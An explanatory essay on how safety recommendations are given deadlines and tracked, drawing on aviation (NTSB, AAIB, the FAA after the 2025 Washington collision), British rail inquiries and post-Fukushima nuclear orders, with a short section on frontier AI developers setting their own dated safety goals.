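# Deadlines and public progress reports for safety recommendations, from transport and nuclear power to frontier AI

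## What does a deadline add to a safety recommendation?

A safety recommendation is a proposal for a change that would reduce a hazard. Accident investigators, public inquiries, coroners, auditors and independent reviewers issue them, usually after something has gone wrong. Each one has an addressee, such as a regulator, a manufacturer, an airline, a hospital or sometimes a trade union, which the issuer expects to act or to explain why it will not. Many safety systems set deadlines for the work because a recommendation is not binding by itself, and an addressee can agree with all of it and still do nothing for years.

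In civil aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines a safety recommendation as a proposal by a safety investigation authority to prevent accidents and incidents, based on an investigation or other sources such as safety studies. Under the regulation, a recommendation may never create a presumption of blame or liability.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) often prefers not to issue a safety recommendation. Its investigators raise safety issues early with the organisations concerned, and if those organisations deal with them, no recommendation follows, according to the AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation* (2018). Formal recommendations therefore tend to cover work that nobody had done by the time the investigators wrote them. Even so, the AAIB made 31 recommendations after the Kegworth air crash of 1989 and 32 after the Shoreham airshow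 accident of 2015. Its American counterpart, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has issued more than 15,800 since 1967. The NTSB follows each one until it closes it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

### Why investigators recommend and do not order

Most legislators have chosen to leave the power to order safety changes with bodies other than the investigators, for reasons of independence and knowledge.

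Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 as an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation, then moved it out of the Department in 1974. The Department regulates the transport system and has operational duties in it, and an accident may point to faults in that system. Congress reasoned, in a passage quoted in the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, that an investigator has to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. European law also requires an investigation authority to be functionally independent of the authorities that certify aircraft, license crews and run air traffic control, and any wider safety analysis it takes on must carry no regulatory responsibility. Turner (2024), writing for the rail regulator, recounts how British railways also came to have separate bodies for standards, investigation and regulation after the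 Ladbroke Grove collision of October 1999, which killed 31 people in London.

Safety recommendations are "not enforceable per se", according to *Issuing Safety Recommendations*, a paper France presented on behalf of the European states in 2008 to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. One reason is that investigators, as the paper acknowledges, may lack the information and experience to judge what a specific change would cost the addressee or how it would affect its operations. The paper therefore advises them to name the objective and leave the method to others. The regulator then weighs all the implications and decides.

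Under this arrangement, investigators understand the hazard best but cannot compel anyone to remove it. The regulator can issue a legally binding order, but it also has to consider costs and competing duties. Investigators therefore have to rely on persuasion, and a published deadline is one of the few things that makes persuasion more effective.

### One recommendation, from issue to closure

Suppose a cargo door opens in flight on a regional turboprop, and investigators find that the crew took off with the door shut but not latched. They recommend that the airline fit all 40 of its aircraft of that type with a horn that sounds if a pilot opens the throttles while a door is unlatched. (A British investigator today would more likely describe the risk and let the airline choose the device.) The airline receives the recommendation on 1 March of Year 1.

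Under the European Union's regulation, the airline has 90 days to say what it has done or is considering and, where appropriate, how long the work will take. If it plans no action, it must give its reasons. The response deadline, by which the addressee must say what it will do, is therefore 30 May. The airline replies ten days early. It accepts the recommendation in full and proposes 31 December of Year 2 as the completion date, by which the change is to be in place. It also offers two milestones, which are dated intermediate steps that an outsider can check. The investigators have 60 days to say whether the reply is adequate, and they say it is, although nothing on any aircraft has changed yet.

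| Step (invented case) | Date due or promised | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | – | 1 March, Year 1 | – |
| Reply | 30 May, Year 1 | 20 May, Year 1 | 10 days early |
| Milestone: approved design | 31 December, Year 1 | 30 September, Year 2 | 9 months late |
| Milestone: 20 aircraft fitted | 30 June, Year 2 | 31 May, Year 3 | 11 months late |
| Completion: 40 aircraft fitted | 31 December, Year 2 | 31 March, Year 4 | 15 months late |
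| Verification | 31 March, Year 3 | 31 July, Year 4 | 16 months late |
| Closure | 30 April, Year 3 | 30 November, Year 4 | 19 months late |

The first sensor design gives false alarms in freezing weather, and the supplier has to replace it. Hangar space then runs short. When the airline reports the fleet complete, an inspector from the regulator tests ten aircraft. This is the verification step, a check by someone other than the people who did the work. The inspector finds that a pilot wearing a headset cannot hear the horn in two of the aircraft. The investigators close the recommendation, meaning that they stop tracking it, only after the airline corrects the fleet.

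The airline replied to the recommendation on time but missed every later date. This didn't break the follow-up rule, because the regulation sets a deadline only for the reply. A public table that recorded only replies would show a perfect record for this airline.

The slippage is 15 months, the gap between the first published completion date and the real one. This is a slightly misleading measure of danger, since some aircraft got their horn sooner than others. If fitting runs at an even pace between the dates in the table, the first 20 aircraft are on average 10 months late and the last 20 are on average 13 months late, which adds up to 460 extra aircraft-months of flying without the horn. The milestones would have made the delay visible early, because the design date was missed a year before the completion date fell due. An airline that had published only the final date would have looked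 punctual throughout that year.

The airline could also have made itself look punctual by announcing in January of Year 3 that 31 March of Year 4 would replace its original completion date, then finishing on that day. Moving a deadline back and measuring progress against the new date is called re-baselining. It is sometimes reasonable, as when a design turns out to need more testing, but readers can judge that only if they can still see the original date.

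### Acceptance, implementation and effect

Whether a recommendation was accepted, whether it was carried out and whether it worked are separate facts, and careful investigators use different terms for the first two. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* uses "Open – Acceptable Response" for a planned action that would comply with the recommendation once complete, and "Closed – Acceptable Action" for one that the recipient has completed. The AAIB warns that when it rates a reply adequate, it is judging only the reply, and the work may not be finished.

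It is harder to establish whether an action works than whether it has been completed. Since 2019 the AAIB has monitored the progress of the actions that addressees promise, but it does not offer an opinion on how well those actions work. A recent American case suggests that this distinction matters in practice. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and nine passengers. The NTSB found that a missing lock ring had let a nut unscrew in the mechanism that sets the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, and the pilot had lost control of the aircraft's pitch. In April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, the NTSB closed three of the resulting recommendations as satisfactorily done. For two of them, the manufacturer had rewritten its maintenance manual. One of these changes requires mechanics to replace the lock ring at every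 repair or disassembly instead of judging whether the old one can be reused. For the third, the manufacturer had sent all operators a message saying that certain moisture seals, which can make the part harder to assemble correctly, were not approved.

All three look like sensible actions. But the manufacturer finishes its task when it sends a message, and the hazard falls only when operators find the seals and remove them. Similarly, in the invented fleet, what matters is whether crews still begin take-off with unlatched doors. Nobody can tell that from a completion date, and because such accidents are rare, finding out from incident reports could take years.

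### The case for a date

The first thing a deadline adds is a place in the queue. *Recommendations but no action*, a study by a group of health organisations published by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reports that hospitals and other providers described being "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations from various bodies and did not know where to begin. Providers also had mandatory regulatory actions to complete. Few recommendations required a formal reply, and most came without a costing, so those that happened to fit existing funding were more likely to go ahead. An undated recommendation will therefore tend to wait behind work that has a date or a budget, however serious the hazard it addresses.

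Dates also let outsiders check progress. A journalist, a bereaved relative or a member of parliament usually cannot judge whether an engineering programme is going well, but anyone can see that 31 December has passed and work on the fleet is unfinished. Without a date, an organisation can say "we are working on it" indefinitely. Several systems therefore ask for a timetable at the outset. The US Chemical Safety Board, whose recommendations are not mandatory, includes a written timetable for completion in its definition of an acceptable open response. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the NTSB within 90 days and to include a proposed timetable with any acceptance.

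A deadline also forces somebody to notice when safety work drifts. Such work more often stalls because an engineer leaves, a supplier is late, or money goes to other priorities in the next year's budget than because someone decides to stop it. The NTSB can mark an open response as unacceptable when it believes the addressee is not acting in a timely manner, which requires some idea of how long the work should take. Its policy, according to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading, calls for completion within three to five years of issue. That is a loose standard for any single repair, but it sets a point after which delay should no longer be tolerated.

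A deadline shows when the recipient of a recommendation has failed to act on time, but it carries no penalty by itself. The argument for deadlines therefore depends on someone with influence over the recipient caring about that failure.

### The case against

The most common objection to deadlines is that they reward easy work. Suppose an addressee has 30 recommendations due by the end of the year and expects the public to count how many it has finished. It will revise the manuals, hold the training day and send the circular before it starts on anything that needs new hardware. By December it may report that 27 of the 30 are complete, even though the remaining three address most of the danger.

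Addressees may also complete a recommendation only superficially. *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work* (Macrae, 2025) lists eight problems with recommendations in healthcare. One is that mandatory or directive instructions can lead to box-ticking that leaves the underlying risk unchanged. Another is that recommendations which present a definitive solution can stop people from exploring locally to learn what would work. A fixed date plausibly makes both problems worse, because exploring takes longer than ticking a box. The extreme result is a paper commitment, a promise that the addressee accepts, dates or marks complete without a matching reduction in the hazard. But Macrae also lists the opposite problem, in which nobody is clearly responsible for following up a recommendation and the duty to act lapses.

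The most serious objection, to my mind's eye of any engineer, is that a deadline can hurry a bad fix.

In the invented case, the airline could have met its completion date by fitting the first sensor, despite its false alarms. Crews who hear one every cold morning soon learn to ignore the horn, so the fleet might have ended up less safe than before. ICAO's 2008 paper notes that some recommendations need further research and testing before anyone can settle on a method. The NTSB closes a recommendation as "Reconsidered" if the addressee persuades it that the action would not be effective or might create other problems. But the providers in the HSSIB study often felt unable to reject a safety recommendation, even when it did not suit their patients.

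Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the addressee already knows what to do. Replacing a lock ring at every repair is a known remedy, and a firm completion date for it has little downside. A new sensor is a development project, and a completion date set on day 80 is largely a guess. It may be wiser in that case to set a firm date for choosing and testing a design, and to set the completion date afterwards. Defenders of deadlines can accept this without giving up much, but they cannot accept an open-ended period of study, because an addressee that wants to avoid the work will also ask for more research.

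### Where the dates come from in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually set their own dated safety goals rather than respond to an outside investigator's recommendations. They often do this alongside a frontier AI safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. For example, Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, non-binding goals, in February 2026.

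The airline in the invented case proposed its own completion date, as an AI developer might, but others identified the problem, judged whether the airline's response was adequate and decided when to close the file. An AI developer that writes its own goal may pick the hazard, word the remedy, choose the date and declare the work done.

A developer that sets its own safety goals knows its systems, costs and staffing far better than an outside investigator would, so the worry about recommendations from people who lack operational knowledge mostly doesn't apply. But the worry about easy work grows, because the developer can leave the hardest item off the list before anyone outside sees it. If an airline completes 27 of 30 recommendations, the public can read about the three it hasn't finished. A developer that completes all 30 of its own goals has given much weaker evidence of safety, unless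 outsiders know independently what the list should have included.

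## How do accident investigators obtain a dated answer?

Most accident investigators can expect a reply by a fixed date and can ask that it include a completion date. In the United States, a statute requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the NTSB, while other recipients answer because the NTSB asks them to.

### The American statute, step by step

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. The reply must say whether the Secretary intends to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. It must include "a proposed timetable for completing the procedures" for whatever the Secretary adopts, and detailed reasons for any full or partial refusal. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the response in a free online database, as Congress has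 required since 2024. Before that, it only had to make copies available at a reasonable cost.

The timetable covers only the procedures for adopting the recommendation, which for a regulator often means writing a new rule. A rule can give aircraft owners years to fit new equipment, so the timetable may end well before they install it. The dates are also only proposals, and § 1135 contains no penalty for missing them.

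Each year the Secretary must send Congress and the NTSB a list of unfinished recommendations on air carrier operations under Part 121 of the federal aviation rules, which covers the scheduled airlines. The list must give a proposed completion date for each recommendation and explain any missed deadline. Section 1135 requires no such list for railways, lorries or small charter aircraft.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 instructions on these recommendations with a new order on 28 July. The order applies the 90-day limit to the Department's agencies and shortens it to 30 days for recommendations the NTSB marks urgent. An agency that adopts a recommendation in full must supply "a justifiable timeline". Agencies must also meet the NTSB at least quarterly, report any impasse to the Secretary's policy office, and send that office the status and next steps for every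 open recommendation by 1 December each year.

These are useful additions, since the statute regulates only the first reply. But the order sets no maximum time for completion, and it directs agencies to consider the Department's safety priorities when they choose a timeframe. It also softens the statute's third answer, a refusal, by having agencies "identify barriers" to adoption and explain them instead. An agency could therefore describe a barrier for years without refusing the recommendation.

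### Addressees outside the duty

Section 1135 requires only the Secretary to reply within 90 days. For the NTSB's other addressees, including companies, state governments and the armed forces, the deadline is a request. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, propose a timeline for completion and send an update at least once a year.

Some recipients never reply, and the NTSB closes their recommendations under a separate label. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) gives a recommendation the status "unacceptable" if 270 days pass without a response. A legal duty to reply would not necessarily solve this, since coroners in England and Wales do not always get the replies they are legally entitled to.

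### International, European and British rail rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's standards for accident investigation, also uses a 90-day period. Article 18 of the European Union's regulation on air accident investigation builds on the annex. The arrangement is different on British railways, where the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) makes the recommendations and the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), follows them up.

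| System | Who must reply | Time allowed | Date for the work | Who judges the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, § 1135 | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Required with any acceptance | NTSB, with no time limit in § 1135 |
| ICAO, Annex 13 | The state that receives the recommendation | 90 days | Not required | No formal verdict required |
| EU, Article 18 | Any addressee | 90 days | "Where appropriate" | The investigators, within 60 days |
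| UK rail | ORR, after consulting the company | Normally within a year | Usually given for unfinished work | ORR, which reports to RAIB |

Annex 13 governs dealings between states. A state that receives a recommendation from foreign investigators must tell them what preventive action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. The reply does not have to include any dates.

Article 18 has a much broader scope than § 1135 because it applies to companies as well as authorities. A European airline breaches the regulation if it ignores its national investigators, whereas § 1135 does not require an American airline to answer the NTSB. However, European investigators have a weaker right to demand a date than the NTSB has when it addresses the Secretary.

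European investigators have 60 days to tell an addressee whether they accept its plan. This limit matters because the addressee can reasonably hold off spending money until it knows. The investigators must also give reasons if they disagree with the addressee's decision to do nothing.

In British rail, RAIB normally addresses a recommendation to the regulator, the ORR, even when a train operator or Network Rail, which owns most of the track, will have to do the work. The ORR passes it to the company to consider and, where appropriate, act on, and then reviews the reply. It reports to RAIB whether the company has acted, is still acting or has given good reasons for not doing so. The recommendation isn't an order, but a company is probably less inclined to send a vague reply to a body that can enforce health and safety law on the railway. The drawback is that the investigators don't decide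 for themselves whether a reply is good enough, and the ORR may be slow to criticise a company's plan if the ORR's own supervision was part of the problem.

### How the NTSB grades an answer

The NTSB marks every recommendation "Open – Await Response" on the day of issue. Once a reply arrives, the status is "Open – Response Received" until the Board members approve the staff's evaluation. The NTSB then classifies the reply as acceptable, an acceptable alternate, or unacceptable, and later closes the recommendation under a matching label.

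An alternate answer proposes a different way to reach the same objective. Suppose the airline in the invented cargo-door case had offered, instead of a warning horn, a lock that keeps the throttles closed while a door is unlatched. If the NTSB thought this would prevent the same accident, it would mark the plan "Open – Acceptable Alternate Response", and "Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action" after the airline had fitted the locks. This lets the addressee use its better knowledge of its own equipment, but the investigators still decide whether the alternative is acceptable.

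The NTSB uses "Open – Unacceptable Response" for slow work and for disagreements in which it still hopes to change the addressee's mind. "Closed – Unacceptable Action" usually means that the NTSB has given up and closed the file without the work being done. The addressee still disagrees, the NTSB has no further evidence to offer, and more letters would not help.

Closure covers very different outcomes. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations associated with its Most Wanted List of advocacy priorities. Recipients had done what the NTSB asked in four cases, found an acceptable alternative in one and exceeded the request in another. The NTSB classed the seventh closure as unacceptable. It closed the eighth recommendation because a newer one, which was still open, had replaced it. Two of the eight closures therefore did not represent repairs, and the other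 six do not by themselves show that the hazard was gone.

### What the acceptance rate measures

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 12 closed as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90%. The NTSB's website, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures for the same year, a rate of 88%. The counts may differ because the two sources use different counting rules.

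The denominator in both cases is the recommendations that the NTSB closed during the year, so it leaves out all those still open, including some that the addressee and the NTSB have been arguing about for a decade. The annual report also breaks the figures down for the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, which makes the effect of this omission easy to see.

| Addressee, 2025 | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share of closures | Open as unacceptable at year end |
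|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

The highway agency has a perfect acceptance rate and the most open recommendations with unacceptable responses. An agency can keep its rate high by never letting a dispute reach the point where the NTSB gives up. Dividing the year's 36 acceptable closures by the whole backlog would be equally misleading, because the backlog built up over many years. A better measure would be the number of recommendations from a given year that the addressees had completed after three, five and ten years.

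From 2021 to 2025 the NTSB closed an average of 188 recommendations a year as acceptable, so 113 was a poor total for one year, although the annual report notes that the number fluctuates for various reasons.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB adopted its final report, with 50 recommendations, on 27 January 2026 and posted the formal letters on 17 February.

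In those letters the NTSB (2026) addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The Army received eight, a Department of War policy board on aviation five, the Department of Transportation two, the Department of Transportation's inspector general one, and RTCA, an organisation that develops technical standards for aviation, one. The Army, the policy board and RTCA are outside the Department of Transportation, so § 1135 does not cover the 14 recommendations they received. The NTSB asked in each letter for a response within 90 days of the letter's date. It set no completion date in any of the 33 recommendations to the FAA, so any such date had to come from the FAA itself.

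The FAA's reply appeared on the NTSB's website on 18 May, the last day of the window. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, first reported that the FAA had fully addressed six recommendations and planned to fully address more than half of all the recommendations by the end of 2026. An FAA spokesperson later corrected the figures to seven recommendations and the end of 2027. The correction moved the main completion date back a year soon after it became public, and it is unclear whether the first date was a mistake or the plan had changed.

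The FAA also promised an update on every recommendation by 31 May 2027. Its answers on individual subjects varied a good deal.

| Subject | The FAA's answer in May 2026 | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Internal order on helicopter route charts | Updating it | December 2026 |
| Hourly arrivals at the airport | Will decide after an analysis | 2027 |
| Grading of the control tower, which affects pay | Will conduct another analysis | 2027 |
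| Cockpit displays of nearby traffic | "Will initiate rulemaking" | None |
| Newer collision-avoidance system | Will update technical standards first | None |
| Agreed spacing between aircraft at major airports | Reviewing | None |
| One radio frequency for helicopters and airliners | Reviewing | None |

The last two answers expose a gap in the statute. Section 1135 provides for adoption, partial adoption and refusal, but not for "reviewing". Because it requires a timetable only with an adoption, an undecided agency can argue that it doesn't have to give a date. The FAA could have given a date for each decision, as it did for the arrival rate, even if it would be unreasonable to expect a regulator to settle 33 technical questions in 90 days.

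The day after the reply appeared, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had accomplished several of its 35 recommendations (apparently including the two sent to the Department) and had 19 in progress. Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the NTSB had signed off on only two, according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). Both agencies were counting finished work, but the FAA's count of seven was its assessment of its own work.

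Some of the difference may have arisen because the FAA took alternate action. In March 2026 it stopped controllers in busy airspace from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by eye. Controllers must now use radar to keep them set distances apart. The FAA (2026) claimed that this exceeded what the NTSB had recommended. Bedford offered it to the senators as "an alternative means of compliance" in place of changes to aviation charts, and left the NTSB to decide whether it was acceptable. His argument is good, since a mandatory distance should protect a crew that never looks at the chart. However, the restriction was still a temporary notice at the time.

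### The dispute over traffic displays

The longest-running disagreement is about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA has required it in busy airspace since 2020. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the pilot where nearby aircraft are. Since February 2008, the NTSB has pressed for a requirement that aircraft carry ADS-B In.

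The Air Current traced what happened after two sightseeing aeroplanes collided at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019. In 2021 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B systems on commuter and charter aircraft. The FAA agreed that the systems contributed to safety but preferred voluntary adoption, because a rule could take several years. In 2022 the NTSB told the FAA that this was not enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that it would pursue no further ADS-B requirements, and it repeated the refusal in 2024. The NTSB received a reply each time, but operators still did not have to install the equipment.

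After the Washington collision, the FAA shifted its position slightly and promised to start a rulemaking on equipment, but added that legislation could dictate the timing or the approach. Bedford told the senators that he did not want to start on one approach and then find that Congress had chosen another. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026), he also argued that a built-in display could take a decade to become standard, and that pilots could have the information much sooner on the tablets they already carry.

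These are serious reasons, and duplicated rulemaking does waste time. But the Senate and the House had each passed a bill and could not agree on a joint one. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that Bedford acknowledged in July that the FAA could move forward on ADS-B without Congress, although he would prefer its direction. The FAA was therefore choosing to wait for Congress, and nobody could say when a joint bill would pass.

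On 27 July, six months after the final report, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She called every day without all 50 recommendations in place an unacceptable risk. Her criticism is slightly unfair to the FAA, given the new separation rule, and much of the statement was directed at Congress, which had left for its August recess without a final bill. The Department signed its new order on handling NTSB recommendations the next day.

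The NTSB made its verdict public on 14 September, when it told Reuters that 11 of the FAA's 33 replies were unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). That was 119 days after the replies appeared, about twice the time that European investigators have. The reply on ADS-B In was among the 11. According to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*, the NTSB thought the FAA had still not indicated whether it would pursue a rule requiring the equipment, so the promise to "initiate rulemaking" had evidently not persuaded it. Homendy said simulations showed that the equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

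On 17 November Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that the House and Senate had agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation. Cruz thought Congress could pass the bill by the end of the year, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. A day after the announcement, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review that Congress had commissioned. It found that some of the weaknesses identified after the collision persisted and added 25 recommendations, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), citing the trade site AeroTime.

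### What a duty to reply is worth

The legal duty in § 1135 may not explain why the FAA answered on time, because the Army had no such duty and its replies appeared only one day later. The Army agreed with seven of its eight recommendations, or at least with their intent. Both organisations had just been involved in the deadliest American air accident since 2001, and bereaved families and senators were watching. A legal duty probably matters more for recommendations that get no press coverage, such as those that follow a minor derailment.

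The duty to reply forces an agency to put its position in writing, which is useful even when the position is bad. The FAA's earlier refusals on ADS-B In showed Congress that persuasion had failed and that more letters were unlikely to help. A vague reply is less useful, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agency is working on the problem or avoiding it.

Two modest changes would make it harder for addressees to keep giving vague replies. An addressee that is still reviewing a recommendation could be required to give a date for its decision, and the 90-day limit could apply to every later letter as well as the first. The Department's new quarterly meetings partly achieve the second change. But neither change would let the NTSB set a completion date. When an agency keeps answering and keeps declining, somebody with the power to give orders has to set the date, as Congress did when it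 required railways to install positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before certain kinds of accident.

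## Who sets the completion date, and when is it binding?

Congress set the deadline for positive train control by statute, but most completion dates come from a weaker source, such as a suggestion in an inquiry's report or an offer in a company's letter. A date is binding only if someone can punish the recipient for missing it. American workplace regulators, for example, fined BP for not finishing repairs it had agreed to make after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. Even a binding date may change, because whoever can enforce it can usually also move it.

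### What the British rail inquiries asked for

In September 1997 a passenger train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two years later another train passed a red signal on the same main line and caused the Ladbroke Grove collision. Professor John Uff led the Southall inquiry and Lord Cullen, a judge, led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. Together they ran a third, into systems that stop trains at red signals. Between February 2000 and September 2001 they published four reports with 295 recommendations, according to *Rail inquiries* (2004) by the Health and Safety Commission (HSC), then the railway safety regulator.

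Neither Uff nor Cullen could order anyone to act, but they attached dates to many of their recommendations. Uff proposed two years to carry out the Southall report, according to *Southall rail inquiry recommendations* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Cullen gave the industry six months to rewrite its standard on how well drivers can see and read signals, and three years for some of the changes in his second report. The joint inquiry wanted the government to require full automatic train protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The train operators welcomed Cullen's first report but worried that the industry could not change so fast, according to Public Finance's *Railtrack slammed on safety* (2001).

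The dates mattered mainly because ministers and the HSC pressed for them to be met. Two weeks after Cullen's first report, a minister told Parliament that he had asked the HSC to report back within six months, and that its chair had given the industry one month to say how it would carry out the 89 recommendations (Hansard, 2001). The HSC published an action plan that November (Hansard, 2002).

Follow-up on Southall was thinner. The HSC published progress reports in August 2000 and February 2001. When an MP asked in December 2001 what had happened since, the minister replied that the industry owed no further reports until the two-year period ended in February 2002 (Hansard, 2001). Outsiders therefore had no new progress report to check during the second half of that period. The HSC later grouped all 295 recommendations under eight headings in a single progress report, but said it would still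 track each one (Hansard, 2002).

| HSC progress report | Recommendations still open beforehand | Newly counted as complete | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | 295 | 179 | 116 |
| August 2003 | 116 | 37 | 79 |
| September 2004 | 79 | 52 | 27 |

By September 2004, three years after the last inquiry report, the HSC counted 91% of the recommendations as complete. This is a good record for non-binding recommendations, although the count relied heavily on the industry's reports about its own work.

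Of the 27 unfinished recommendations, nine were past the inquiries' dates, nine had never had a date, and nine were due in 2004 or later, eight of them that same month. The earliest date was March 2001, the month the joint inquiry reported, so the inquiry presumably wanted immediate action.

Fifteen of the 27 concerned accident investigation. The government had established the Rail Accident Investigation Branch but was still waiting for legislation to set out its legal framework, which railway companies could not speed up. (Changes to institutions have also taken time since the Grenfell Tower fire in London. The government finished moving staff into a separate building safety regulator only in June 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).) The Health and Safety Commission gave two other reasons for delay. Some problems were interconnected, and the industry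 was studying some issues more broadly than the inquiry had asked. The regulator thought the broader study of carriage safety was a sensible reason to be late.

The regulator and the industry agreed new dates for the late work, a practice known as re-baselining. But the HSC also published the inquiries' original dates for everything unfinished, so readers could still work out how far each date had slipped.

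Cullen's six-month deadline for the signal-sighting standard shows how a tight date can work. Maxwell (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove*, recalls preparing the new version at Railtrack, which then owned the network. He thought the deadline "a tall order", and some in the industry disliked changes that would make signalling projects more expensive, but the standard came into force on time. Maxwell then travelled the country training people to use it, and their feedback persuaded him to revise it again. The second version left more room for local judgement and has lasted. The deadline had produced a usable first draft, which was probably worth having early because a document is easier to correct than a sensor already fitted to 40 aircraft.

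### One train protection system with a legal date and one without

The railways were also installing the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The deadline for this work was legally binding. The HSC had recommended regulations on train protection in 1998 (Hansard, 2002), and the government made them in 1999. They required a working system across the network by the end of 2003 (Hansard, 2001), and the industry met the deadline.

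The programme met a slightly reduced version of the requirement. In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive, which did the HSC's monitoring, exempted some places where TPWS would have enforced speed limits, including temporary restrictions. The industry had produced evidence that the costs there were high and the risks low, and that TPWS controlled speeding less well than was expected when the regulations were written. This seems a reasonable use of an exemption, but a report saying only that the programme finished on time would omit it.

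The joint inquiry's larger request was for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed continuously. The dates for installing it depended on regulations that ministers had not yet made. In April 2002 the industry published what it considered a feasible timetable, and the government asked the HSC to review the costs and timing (Hansard (2002)). The Commission for Integrated Transport, which advised the government, objected to the recommendation that all high-speed trains have the system by 2010. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Improved braking delayed*, the only version then available would reduce the number of trains a line could carry and push passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die.

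Almost two decades later, ORR (2021) explained that TPWS had cut the risk from trains passing red signals so much that it was no longer reasonably practicable to install ETCS purely for protection. The rail regulator still wanted the industry to produce a plan for fitting ETCS as old signalling wore out. The HSC had by then closed the ETCS recommendations, based on the industry's plans at the time.

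TPWS was the simpler system to add to an existing railway, and ministers were more likely to legislate for something they knew the industry could do, so the comparison doesn't establish that legal dates work better than an inquiry's. It does suggest that a quick partial fix can remove much of the case for the slower, better one. Forgoing the better fix may be right if the remaining risk is small, but someone should decide that openly instead of letting the later date lapse.

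The inquiry into the 2003 Waterfall derailment in New South Wales, which killed seven people, avoided setting an unrealistic date by asking for automatic train protection "within a reasonable time". In 2010 the next milestone was a Treasury review, according to *Waterfall Report 22 2010* (2010). A decade later the recommendation was one of two still open out of 177, according to *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident*. For a project of this size, whether an inquiry sets a date may matter less than whether anyone with money and legal power adopts one.

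### The American orders after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can set deadlines and enforce them. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. That July, an NRC task force recommended changes to American plants. It thought the plants could keep running in the meantime, because a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and existing measures would reduce the harm. The Commission then sorted the proposals by urgency and readiness. Work on some could start without delay, while others needed more study or specialists who were busy with the urgent work.

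On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. EA-12-049 required reactors to be able to keep their fuel cool after a long loss of power, largely with portable pumps and generators. EA-12-051 required reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel, because people at Fukushima could not tell whether one of the pools was running dry. EA-12-050 required sturdier vents on 31 boiling-water reactors with older containment designs, so operators could release pressure before it damaged the building around the reactor.

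The NRC set each operating plant's completion date by formula. The operator had to submit a full plan by 28 February 2013 and finish the work within two refuelling cycles of submitting it, or by 31 December 2016 if that came sooner. American reactors usually shut down to refuel every 18 or 24 months, and some of the connections for pumps and cables are much easier to install while the reactor is off. The formula let operators do the work during shutdowns they would have scheduled anyway.

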